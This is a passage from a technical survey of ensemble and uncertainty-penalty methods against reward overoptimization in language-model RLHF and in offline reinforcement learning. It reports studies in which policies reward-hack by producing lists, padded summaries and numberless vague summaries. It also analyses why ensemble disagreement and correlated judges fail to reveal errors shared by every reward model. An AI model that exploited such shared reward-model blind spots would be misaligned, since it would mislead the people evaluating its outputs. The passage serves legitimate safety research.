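In a summarization task, optimizing the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to significant overoptimization. Zhai and colleagues reported that adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated it. The penalty lowered the ensemble's final score but raised the final gold score. They suggested that the penalty keeps the language model away from unfamiliar responses, including good ones.

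### An uncertainty estimate from one reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, dispensed with the ensemble. The last step of a reward model multiplies a list of internal values, e(x, y), by a list of weights to get the score. Zhang and colleagues estimate how uncertain those final weights are for a given response:

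u(x, y) = b √( e(x, y)ᵀ S⁻¹ e(x, y) ), where S = κI + Σ e eᵀ

The sum runs over the responses in the training pairs, κ is a small constant, and b is the same for every response. Apart from b, the formula has the same form as the input-dependent part of the uncertainty in Bayesian linear regression. Suppose each response has two internal values, κ = 1, and all 99 training responses have the values (1, 0). A new response with (1, 0) then gets an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with (0, 1) gets b.

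The estimate depends on how unfamiliar a response is, so it suits a search that leaves the training data better than disagreement does. But the matrix S contains no information about which responses people preferred. If the raters consistently favoured long answers for bad reasons, a long answer similar to those in the training data would get low uncertainty and too high a score. The variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has the same limitation.

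Zhang and colleagues first tested the estimate with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. During PPO training, the estimate rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, and on summaries it did not rise steadily.

They then used the estimate in two ways. The simpler way subtracts a penalty from each response's score. Their main method, AdvPO, looks for the final weights, within a plausible range, that are least favourable to the language model as a whole, and trains the language model against those. Penalising each response separately can mean using different worst-case weights for different responses, even if no single set fits them all. AdvPO uses one set for all of them, so it is less pessimistic. It also measures the score relative to reference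 responses, such as summaries written by people.

For the final comparison, they trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers judge the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty against plain PPO | +6.5 | +20 |
| Simple penalty against a penalized ensemble | +8.5 | +38 |
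| AdvPO against plain PPO | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | +10 | +16 |
| AdvPO against a penalized ensemble | +12.5 | +57 |
| AdvPO against a LoRA ensemble | +46.5 | +68 |

Both uncertainty methods beat plain PPO. On summaries, however, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 to 16 points when PPO also had the reference responses, so much of that lead probably came from the references.

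The ensembles did poorly in this comparison. Both methods beat the penalized ensemble by at least as much as they beat plain PPO, which suggests that the ensemble was no better than plain PPO. The LoRA ensemble looks even worse, despite the success Zhai and colleagues had reported. This evidence is indirect because the table doesn't compare either ensemble with plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues also built the competing systems themselves, and the penalized ensemble's members were smaller than their own reward model.

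### Errors shared by every member

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether an ensemble's members differ enough if they all start from the same pretrained network. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helping users in dialogue, and writing summaries that are consistent with a news article.

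On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about responses selected by search. In one test, a reward model of the largest size picked the best of 64 summaries, and by its own scores these averaged 2.21 points higher than a single sample. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretrained copy, and 1.68 when scored by models from other copies. About a quarter of the original gain therefore came from quirks of the model that picked the summaries, and scoring with another model from the same pretrained copy removed only roughly half of that excess.

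An ensemble with a different pretrained copy for each member should be better at exposing such quirks, and it was. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, as the judge of true quality. It compared the best of 64 summaries with a summary from the original language model:

| Reward models (3 billion parameters) | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
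| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

The average single reward model won 85.3 percent of the time. Changing the pretraining helped more than changing the rule for combining scores, and the plain mean usually did at least as well as the cautious rules. With the smallest reward models, the cautious rules did slightly better on this task, probably because individual members made larger errors.

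Overoptimization appeared again under PPO. The next table shows the judge's average score for Reddit summaries after training with a KL weight β of 0.03 or 0.01. The lower weight lets the language model move further from where it started.

| Reward model | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | −0.46 → −1.78 | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.59 → 1.73 |
| Same pretraining, mean | −0.46 → −1.31 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 2.09 → 2.36 |
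| Different pretraining, mean | −0.34 → −0.82 | 1.85 → 2.04 | 2.00 → 2.37 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | −0.25 → −0.96 | 1.71 → 2.02 | 2.00 → 2.40 |

With the smallest reward models, further optimization lowered quality in every case, even with the standard deviation subtracted. At the middle size, quality in this table kept improving only for the ensembles with different pretraining. At the largest size, the judge found no decline.

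But the judge, T5-XXL, had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, compare pairs of responses. Its ratings also favored ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more reward hacking under PPO than T5-XXL's did. Even at the largest size, PaLM-2-Large's ratings fell as training moved the language model further from the original.

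They then read the optimized responses and identified five changes that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to roughly 50 percent.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage that these summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
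- News summaries also left out most numbers, which made them less specific and so harder to contradict.

The preference data gave only weak support for these habits. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, for example, but the summaries they preferred were still far shorter than the optimized ones. The data showed no preference for lists.

### Why the studies reached different conclusions

The studies differ in their ensembles, in how hard they searched and in how they measured true quality.

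| Study | Members | Search | Judge of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Same pretraining, different training seeds | Best of 12,500; 3,000 PPO steps | Gold model that had labelled the training pairs |
| Zhai and colleagues | Same network, different LoRA corrections | PPO | Gold models; for summaries, the one that had labelled the training pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | One reward model | PPO | Gold model, then GPT-4 and people |
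| Eisenstein and colleagues | Same or different pretraining | Best of 64; 20,000 PPO steps | T5-XXL, PaLM-2-Large and inspection of the text |

The design of the ensembles can't explain the disagreement, because the least diverse ensembles gave the most favourable results. The search budget can't explain the results for best-of-n sampling either, since Coste and colleagues drew far more samples. It may explain some of the difference under PPO, where Eisenstein and colleagues used more steps and a higher learning rate, and trained a separate language model roughly to convergence for each KL weight. They argue that following a single run, as Coste and colleagues did, can measure the language model before it has fully exploited the reward model.

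How true quality is judged probably matters most. When a gold model both labels the data and judges the result, its scores are correct by definition, even if it scores lists higher simply for being lists. That experiment has no equivalent of human biases, such as a preference for long answers. Flipping labels at random doesn't add one, because the flips don't favour any particular kind of response. The remaining errors come from imperfect learning, which are the errors most likely to differ between ensemble members.

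Such an experiment can also detect failure only when the gold score falls. Looking at the text revealed the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues reported. Their results are compatible with those of Coste and colleagues if ensembles remove much of the error that varies between reward models but leave the error that the models share.

### Why members agree far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to how ensembles extrapolate. Earlier work had found that disagreement among an ensemble's members measures uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimates it for inputs far from the training data. Optimization can push responses far from that boundary, to places where all the members extrapolate in the same direction.

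A simplified example shows why penalizing the disagreement may not help. Suppose the training summaries vary little in length, and the five members have learned that each extra 100 characters adds 0.20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between members. For a summary t hundred characters longer than usual, the mean score rises by 0.20t and the standard deviation is 0.02t. The disagreement grows but is always a tenth of the apparent gain. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves a gain of 0.18t, so the longest summary still scores highest.

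A variance penalty grows with t², so it eventually stops the search. With λ = 0.5, the penalized score is 0.20t − 0.0002t², which peaks at t = 500, so the optimizer would stop at a summary 50,000 characters too long.

Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in Monte Carlo dropout and other methods that don't account for distance from the training data. Zhang and colleagues' estimate does account for this distance, but measures it only in the reward model's internal representations.

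In 2022, before anyone tried these penalties on language models, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained reward models on resampled versions of a data set and used the models' disagreement to choose which responses people should label next. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), this worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' actual errors. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because all the members came from one pretrained language model, an idea that Eisenstein and colleagues later tested.

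### What disagreement can and cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab turned the distinction between shared and individual errors into algebra. For a given prompt, they write member m's score for a response as

r_m = q + b_m + e_m

where q is the response's true quality, b_m is a constant for that prompt, and e_m is an error that varies from response to response and averages zero over the candidates. The constants raise or lower every candidate equally, so they don't affect which response wins. Assume for simplicity that all members have the same constant.

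Write ē for the average of the members' errors. For any response, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

(1/M) Σ e_m² = ē² + D, where D = (1/M) Σ (e_m − ē)²

The penalized mean subtracts D, the variance of the members' scores. D can be calculated from the scores alone because q is the same for every member and cancels. The other part, ē², comes from the error in the mean score, which the search exploits.

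Now suppose each member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so M members contribute M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives

Var(ē) = σ² (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

Since the two parts must add up to σ², the average disagreement is

E[D] = σ² (M − 1)(1 − ρ) / M

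As the correlation ρ between the reward models' errors rises, the models share more of their error and less of it appears as disagreement. The ensemble therefore looks more certain while its mean score becomes less reliable. If ρ = 1, the disagreement is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error at all.

The formula also gives an effective number of members, M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate. For four members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.65, the variance of the mean error is (1 + 1.95)/4 = 0.74, and the effective number is 1.36. This correlation is realistic, since Afrin and Shihab obtained about 0.65 when they fitted this model to two real reward models.

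No calculation on the scores can recover the shared error. For any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidates, the scores would be exactly the same if the true quality were q + h instead of q and every member's error were e_m − h instead of e_m. For example, if every member gives an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every member overrates it by 3. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding shared errors requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or extra assumptions about the errors.

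### How the error grows with the search

The program picks the response with the highest score, so it tends to pick responses with large positive errors. Errors in the mean score therefore matter more than they would if it picked at random. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for a program that chooses the best of K candidates. They assume that the error ē in the mean score has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, so that E[exp(sē)] ≤ exp(s²v/2) for every s.

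The score of the chosen response can exceed its true quality by no more than the largest error among the candidates, apart from the constant b. For any s > 0,

E[max ē] ≤ (1/s) ln Σ E[exp(sē)] ≤ (ln K)/s + sv/2

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of all the exponentials. The right side is smallest at s = √(2 ln K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

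The table shows this bound for 32 candidates when each member's error has a variance of 1.

| Members | Correlation | Variance of mean error | Average disagreement | Effective members | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.53 | 2.13 |

Averaging four correlated reward models lowers the bound by only 14 percent, compared with 50 percent if they were independent. Adding 96 more barely helps, because averaging can't reduce the error that all the models share.

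The bound on overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. For four correlated members, it rises from 2.26 for 32 candidates to 3.73 for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used. Doubling the 32-candidate bound would take more than a million candidates. The program could also miss a better response, and the expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice the bound.

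This slow growth depends on how the program searches. The bound holds for candidates drawn from a fixed distribution. It also holds for a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors of each new candidate still average zero given all earlier candidates and scores. PPO can violate this condition because it makes the language model more likely to produce whatever scored well before, including responses that every ensemble member overrates. The average error then rises too, and the formula doesn't limit how far.

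### Judging the judge

The outside evidence usually comes from a stronger model acting as a judge, which makes its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if those errors are independent of the ensemble's and have variance τ², they look exactly like an error that the ensemble shares. Every member's measured error contains the judge's error with the opposite sign, so the variance of the mean appears larger by τ², while the disagreement between members stays the same.

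In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, using one judge with noise variance τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.626. Using two judges with independent errors avoids this inflation, because their noise cancels in the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. The covariance gave an estimate of 0.623.

A judge that shares the ensemble's errors makes the ensemble look better than it is, because comparing their scores doesn't reveal those errors. This may be why evaluations by T5-XXL, which was trained on the same data as the reward models it judged, showed less reward hacking than evaluations by PaLM-2-Large.

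Independent reward models are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral. The models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts.

### An audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured these quantities on recent reward models, using small language models to write the responses. In one audit, four reward models from three families had an effective number of only about 1.5. Using all four instead of one lowered the overstatement for the best of 32 responses from 1.19 to 0.80 with one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss of quality compared with the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. A separate reward model was the judge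 in this audit, so its errors affect all these figures.

The second audit avoided that difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models chose among them under six rules. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 percent of the 120 test problems.

| Rule | Share of problems with a correct answer chosen |
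|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| CARE, a method that models shared influences on the scores | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the covariance of errors | 10.8% |

No rule was reliably better than the plain mean, since every difference was within the margin of error. Using all five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The reduction in overstatement was clearer. Only 3 percent of the language model's answers were correct, so the audit is weak evidence of how the rules would compare with a better model. Even the best rule found a correct answer for fewer than a third of the problems that had one.

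Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify the ensembles by using a sample of responses with known quality to prove an upper limit on the overstatement. They estimated the variance of the error and added a margin for the size of the sample. With 80 pairs of responses, the estimated variance was typically 0.017 and the margin was about 0.61. The resulting limit was valid but useless in all 855 cases, because it was never below the largest overstatement that the scoring scale allowed. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

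Other recent work points to shared errors in much larger models. According to Afrin and Shihab, Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that errors were substantially correlated across more than 350 language models, and that models from different developers or with different designs did not necessarily err independently. In 2026, Guneet Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families as a panel of judges and found that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

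### Retraining on what the search finds

If the reward models share an error that can't be detected from their scores, a developer can ask people to label the responses that the search produces and retrain the models on them. This is the counterpart of adversarial training for image classifiers. In a version that Pengyu Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, training alternates between the language model, which learns to raise its score, and the reward model, which learns from data with trusted preferences. Zhang and colleagues object that the language model still trains directly on the estimated reward, so each round remains open to overoptimization.

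The tests of all the penalties described here kept the reward models fixed while the language model changed. Coste and colleagues leave open whether an ensemble would help as much if developers regularly retrained it on new human labels. These labels would provide evidence from outside the ensemble, but only about errors that the search has already found and raters can recognize. If raters also prefer a long answer or a tidy list to a better response, retraining will reinforce the error.

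## Value-function ensembles in offline reinforcement learning

Penalizing disagreement between ensemble members has worked better in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, such as a robot's logs. The agent's own training, not an attacker, leads it to actions whose value it overestimates.

### How training finds the errors

Each entry in the record is a transition (s, a, r, s′), meaning that someone took action a in state s, received reward r and ended up in state s′. For a walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, and the action might be the forces its motors apply. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. Its value function Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one,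 where the discount γ is often 0.99.

Training alternates between two steps. One moves the value function towards a target,

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

and the other changes the policy so that it chooses actions with higher values.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* how these value estimates go wrong. The pair (s, a) comes from the record, but the next action π(s′) comes from the new policy and may appear nowhere in the record. Training never corrects the value of such an action, yet it uses that value to update other estimates. The policy also favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimated values are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is typically about 1.5. If every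 step added that much, the overestimate would build up to about 150 with a discount factor of 0.99.

An agent that can act in the world would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't test its estimates this way, and they often grow without limit while its performance collapses.

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports scores on D4RL, a standard benchmark that includes three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Over 18 datasets, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method with two value networks, averaged 16.2, while behaviour cloning, which only imitates the recorded actions, averaged 49.9. SAC beat behaviour cloning on some datasets, including one that covers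 every stage of a HalfCheetah agent's training, where it scored 86.8 against 62.9. Such a dataset contains many different actions, so fewer of the value estimates go uncorrected.

### Pessimism as the remedy

Agents often explore by adding a bonus to uncertain actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline learning reverses this, because an agent that can't collect new data gains nothing from optimism. A pessimistic agent instead uses a lower confidence bound, which is the mean of an ensemble's estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

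An and colleagues got a similar effect by taking the minimum over N value networks, a method they call SAC-N. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is approximately

m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) σ

where π is the number 3.14159 and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The multiple of σ is 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500, so adding networks makes the agent more cautious.

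Taking the minimum of the ensemble's value estimates helps only if the estimates vary more for unfamiliar actions. They did in a test with ten networks, so the minimum penalized random actions much more than recorded ones. Training pulls all the networks towards the same target at recorded actions but leaves them freer to differ elsewhere. The minimum does not protect against an error shared by all the networks, which raises the mean estimate without increasing the spread.

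### When the gradients align

SAC-N sometimes needed hundreds of networks. An and colleagues traced this to the gradients of the value networks with respect to the action, which measure how each network's estimate changes with the action.

Take a recorded action a on whose value all N networks agree, and let qⱼ be the gradient of network j there, scaled to length one. If the agent moves a short distance k in the direction of a unit vector w, then

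Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k w·qⱼ

The first term is the same for every network, so the variance of the estimates comes entirely from the second:

variance ≈ k² wᵀVw, where V = (1/N) Σ (qⱼ − q̄)(qⱼ − q̄)ᵀ

and q̄ is the average gradient. Since every gradient has length one, the eigenvalues of V add up to 1 − ‖q̄‖².

Now suppose the two least similar gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 − ε. Every other pair is at least that similar, so

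‖q̄‖² = (1/N²) (N + Σ qᵢ·qⱼ over i ≠ j) ≥ 1 − ε(N − 1)/N

and the eigenvalues add up to at most ε(N − 1)/N. With d action dimensions there are d eigenvalues, none of them negative, so the smallest is at most the total divided by d. In that eigenvector's direction,

variance ≤ k² ε (N − 1) / (N d)

If the gradients nearly align, ε is small and the agent can leave the data in this direction with almost no penalty. The total also bounds the largest eigenvalue, so the variance is small in every direction.

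The problem is clearest with two networks and two action dimensions. Let the gradients be (cos θ, sin θ) and (cos θ, −sin θ), so that the first axis bisects the angle between them. If θ is 20 degrees and the agent moves 0.5 along this axis, both estimates rise by 0.47. The variance is zero, so neither the minimum nor a lower confidence bound penalizes the move. A move of 0.5 along the second axis raises one estimate and lowers the other by 0.17, so the networks disagree. With only two networks, there is always a direction that raises both estimates equally, unless their gradients are exactly opposite.

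Three networks whose gradients point 120 degrees apart would close this gap. Their average gradient is zero, and any move lowers at least one estimate by half the distance moved or more. An and colleagues push the ensemble towards this arrangement by adding a penalty on similar gradients to the training loss:

(η / (N − 1)) Σ qᵢ·qⱼ, over all pairs i ≠ j

The resulting method is the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC). If the penalty brings the average gradient to zero, the networks' slopes in any direction also average zero. They can't all be positive, so no small move away from the recorded action raises the minimum.

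EDAC diversifies the gradients without pushing the values of recorded actions apart, whereas Pang and colleagues' method made image classifiers disagree on the training images themselves. An and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement about the values of recorded actions, but on one Walker2d dataset this gave raw returns between 20 and 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. The value estimates either grew without limit or became far too low, because disagreement rose almost as much for recorded actions as for random ones.

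### Ensemble sizes and scores

The table gives D4RL scores, with the number of value networks in brackets. "Medium" records come from a half-trained agent about a third as good as the expert. In the last two tasks, a simulated robotic hand with 24 joints turns a pen.

| Record | Behaviour cloning | SAC (2) | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 0.8 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
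| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.2 | 55.2 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.9 | −0.3 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.7 | 0.7 | 107.4 (100) | 115.1 (10) |
| Average of 18 walking and running records | 49.9 | 16.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 25.8 | 4.3 | 9.5 (100) | 52.1 (20) |
| Pen, demonstrations and a clone of them | 38.3 | −0.8 | 64.1 (100) | 68.2 (20) |

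The diversity term barely changed the average score but cut the number of networks by up to 90 percent. Its effect is clearest when the ensemble size is fixed. These are Hopper scores for 50 networks as the weight η increases:

| Record | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Replay of a half-trained agent's training | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |

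Without the diversity term, an ensemble of 50 networks failed on the medium and expert datasets, though it didn't need the term on the varied replay dataset. On the random dataset the term hurt performance, probably because the recorded actions are poor and the agent has to depart from them to improve. In 2025, *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported the same trade-off. Ensembles trained on narrow expert data were overconfident outside it, and diversity methods such as EDAC could help but lowered performance on other datasets.

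### Pessimism that turns into optimism

SAC-N and EDAC train every network towards one shared, pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that over many updates this can turn the penalty on an action into a bonus. Because networks generalize, lowering the target for one action can raise the estimate for another. Such a bonus appeared in 221 of 1,000 runs of a small simulation.

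Their alternative, MSG, trains each network on its own targets and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation only when it updates the policy. A standard deviation is never negative, so this penalty can't become a bonus. They tested MSG on mazes where the agent has to combine parts of different recorded paths. In the two largest mazes, 64 independent networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely in the mazes, with either four or 64 networks.

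On the walking and running tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that increasing the ensemble size from four to 64 made no difference to MSG and worsened the shared minimum's results on 7 of 12 records. Larger ensembles had helped in An and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit of size seems to depend on other training choices. Ensembles that save computation by sharing most of their weights among members were unreliable in the mazes, much as Zhang and colleagues found for reward models that shared one language model.

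### Penalizing a learned model

An agent can also learn a model of its environment from the record and practise inside it. The model predicts the next state and reward, so the agent can try actions that nobody recorded, but its training may then exploit the model's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an uncertainty penalty, λu(s, a), from each predicted reward. They prove that if u(s, a) is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the return in the penalized model is a lower bound on the true return. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies

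true return of π̂ ≥ max over π of [ true return of π − 2λ × total uncertainty along π's path ]

The policy that produced the record stays where the model is accurate, so π̂ should do about as well or better.

The required λ can be very large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, λ is 99 in one version of the theorem, so the penalty for an error of about 1 percent in the predicted distribution of next states could cancel the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ and set u to the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts for the outcome. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, since each model predicts its own noise.

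The penalty usually helped. On a task that rewarded HalfCheetah for jumping, using data that showed it running, MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best attempt in the data. But on a Hopper dataset that mixed expert and weaker behaviour, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for behaviour cloning.

### Does the uncertainty track the error?

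In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared uncertainty measures with the models' true errors. They first tested each model on records from other policies. They then trained agents in the models without a penalty, selected the agents whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their steps in the real simulator. This second test evaluates the uncertainty measures where optimization has found errors. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that ranking the transitions by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error.

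| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other records | HalfCheetah, exploiting agents | Hopper, other records | Hopper, exploiting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two models | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise, as in MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The correlation fell under optimization for HalfCheetah but hardly changed for Hopper. It did not collapse in either case, whereas it did for image classifiers under attack. The measures also detected large errors better than they detected distance from the data. The models sometimes had low uncertainty far from the data, and in those cases their predictions were often accurate.

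Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's average score from 34.2 to 65.2 by tuning the uncertainty measure, the number of models, the length of the simulated runs and λ separately for each record. A single setting for all records, with λ adjusting automatically, still reached 49.0. When tuned separately, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39. *UNIQ* (2026) rescales ensemble disagreement because its scale depends on the task.

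Recent work mostly supports using disagreement between models to detect model error. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls epistemic uncertainty a good indicator of where a model differs from its environment, provided the model has enough capacity to represent it. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner stops its simulated runs where the models disagree too much. Without this rule, the planner did worse than the policy it was meant to improve.

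States with high model error are not necessarily dangerous, however. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) measured disagreement in about 50,000 states of a simulated robot that senses obstacles with lasers. Disagreement had a correlation of only 0.11 with the robot's closeness to an obstacle and was highest in open areas, so penalizing it would do little to prevent collisions.

### An exact model with wrong values

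Sims and colleagues tested an error-free model by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, which makes penalties like MOPO's zero. The agents failed completely on most tasks, although performance should have improved.

The cause was the short length of the simulated runs. These methods start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps, to keep model errors from building up. Some states can be reached only at the last step, so the agent never tries an action from them. Training therefore never updates the values of these states, but it still uses them in the targets for earlier states. The policy then steers towards whichever of these states have overestimated values. On one task, model errors would have had to produce rewards of around 100 million to explain the inflated values, but the rewards stayed below 10.

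Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on model uncertainty had worked mostly by accident, because they discouraged the agent from reaching these states. When they applied the pessimism to the value function instead, their agents performed well even with the exact model. Low uncertainty about what will happen next is therefore not evidence that the estimated value of that outcome is correct.

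### Why pessimism works better here than on images

The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference. Hopper has three motors, and HalfCheetah and Walker2d have six each, while a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. The gradients of N networks can differ from their average in at most N − 1 independent directions, so five image classifiers respond equally to small changes in at least 3,068 directions. Even if their five gradients were at right angles, a step along the average gradient would change each network's output 45 percent (1/√5) as much as the best step of the same size against that network alone. In Hopper's three dimensions, the gradients of 50 diverse networks can differ in every direction.

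The data also cover the relevant actions better. Most of the walking and running datasets contain about a million transitions, and agents that act with some randomness try many variations of each action. Image collections contain almost none of the changes an attacker can make to a photograph. With less data and more joints, pessimism was less reliable. On the human pen demonstrations, which contain only 5,000 transitions, SAC-N did worse than imitation even with 100 networks. EDAC did much better on them, but no method did well at hammering a nail or moving a ball with the same hand. These tasks are hard in several ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of dimension.

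Large ensembles are also practical to train because the value networks are small. In An and colleagues' tests, training with 500 networks took only about twice as long as training with two. Ensembles of reward models for language models usually have about five members.

Offline agents are also judged by their average return, so an agent can score 100 despite confident errors in states it rarely visits. An attacker of an image classifier looks for this kind of error. The benchmark scores don't show how these agents would perform if someone altered their observations. Yu and colleagues warn that bad actors could exploit learned models' vulnerability to adversarial attack.

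## An agent that optimizes a learned concept under an uncertainty penalty

The offline agents in the D4RL tests received a numerical reward for every recorded step. For many goals, nobody can write down a reward function, so a designer might give the agent examples of good and bad outcomes and let it learn the concept that separates them. The learned concept will fit the examples but may be wrong about cases unlike them, and an agent that searches widely for high scores will often reach such cases. One proposed safeguard is to keep every concept that fits the examples and have the agent avoid, or ask about, any case that those concepts classify differently.

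### Keeping every concept that fits

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the problem of noticing such cases inductive ambiguity identification. They illustrate it with an old parable in which the US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well, but only because the Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days. Sorting the photographs by brightness gave the same answers as sorting them by tank type. A better learner would have kept both hypotheses, noticed that they disagreed about an American tank in sunshine, and asked for a label.

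In "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, a framework from 2008, the learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it asks a person. If one of the hypotheses is right, every answer the learner gives is right, even on an input that an attacker or an optimizer chose to cause an error. Without noise in the labels, each question rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 1,000 hypotheses asks at most 999 questions.

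Taylor and colleagues compare this with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the true one about 95 percent of the time. They consider a 5 percent error rate too high where a single error could do great harm. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones, so it fails if the Soviets start disguising their tanks after learning about the classifier.

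KWIK learning has efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite sets or linear functions of a few variables. Its guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. A Bayesian learner can replace the unanimous vote with a posterior and an uncertainty penalty, but it too needs the right hypotheses. For example, it will be unsure about American tanks in sunshine only if its model includes a variable for how much brightness matters.

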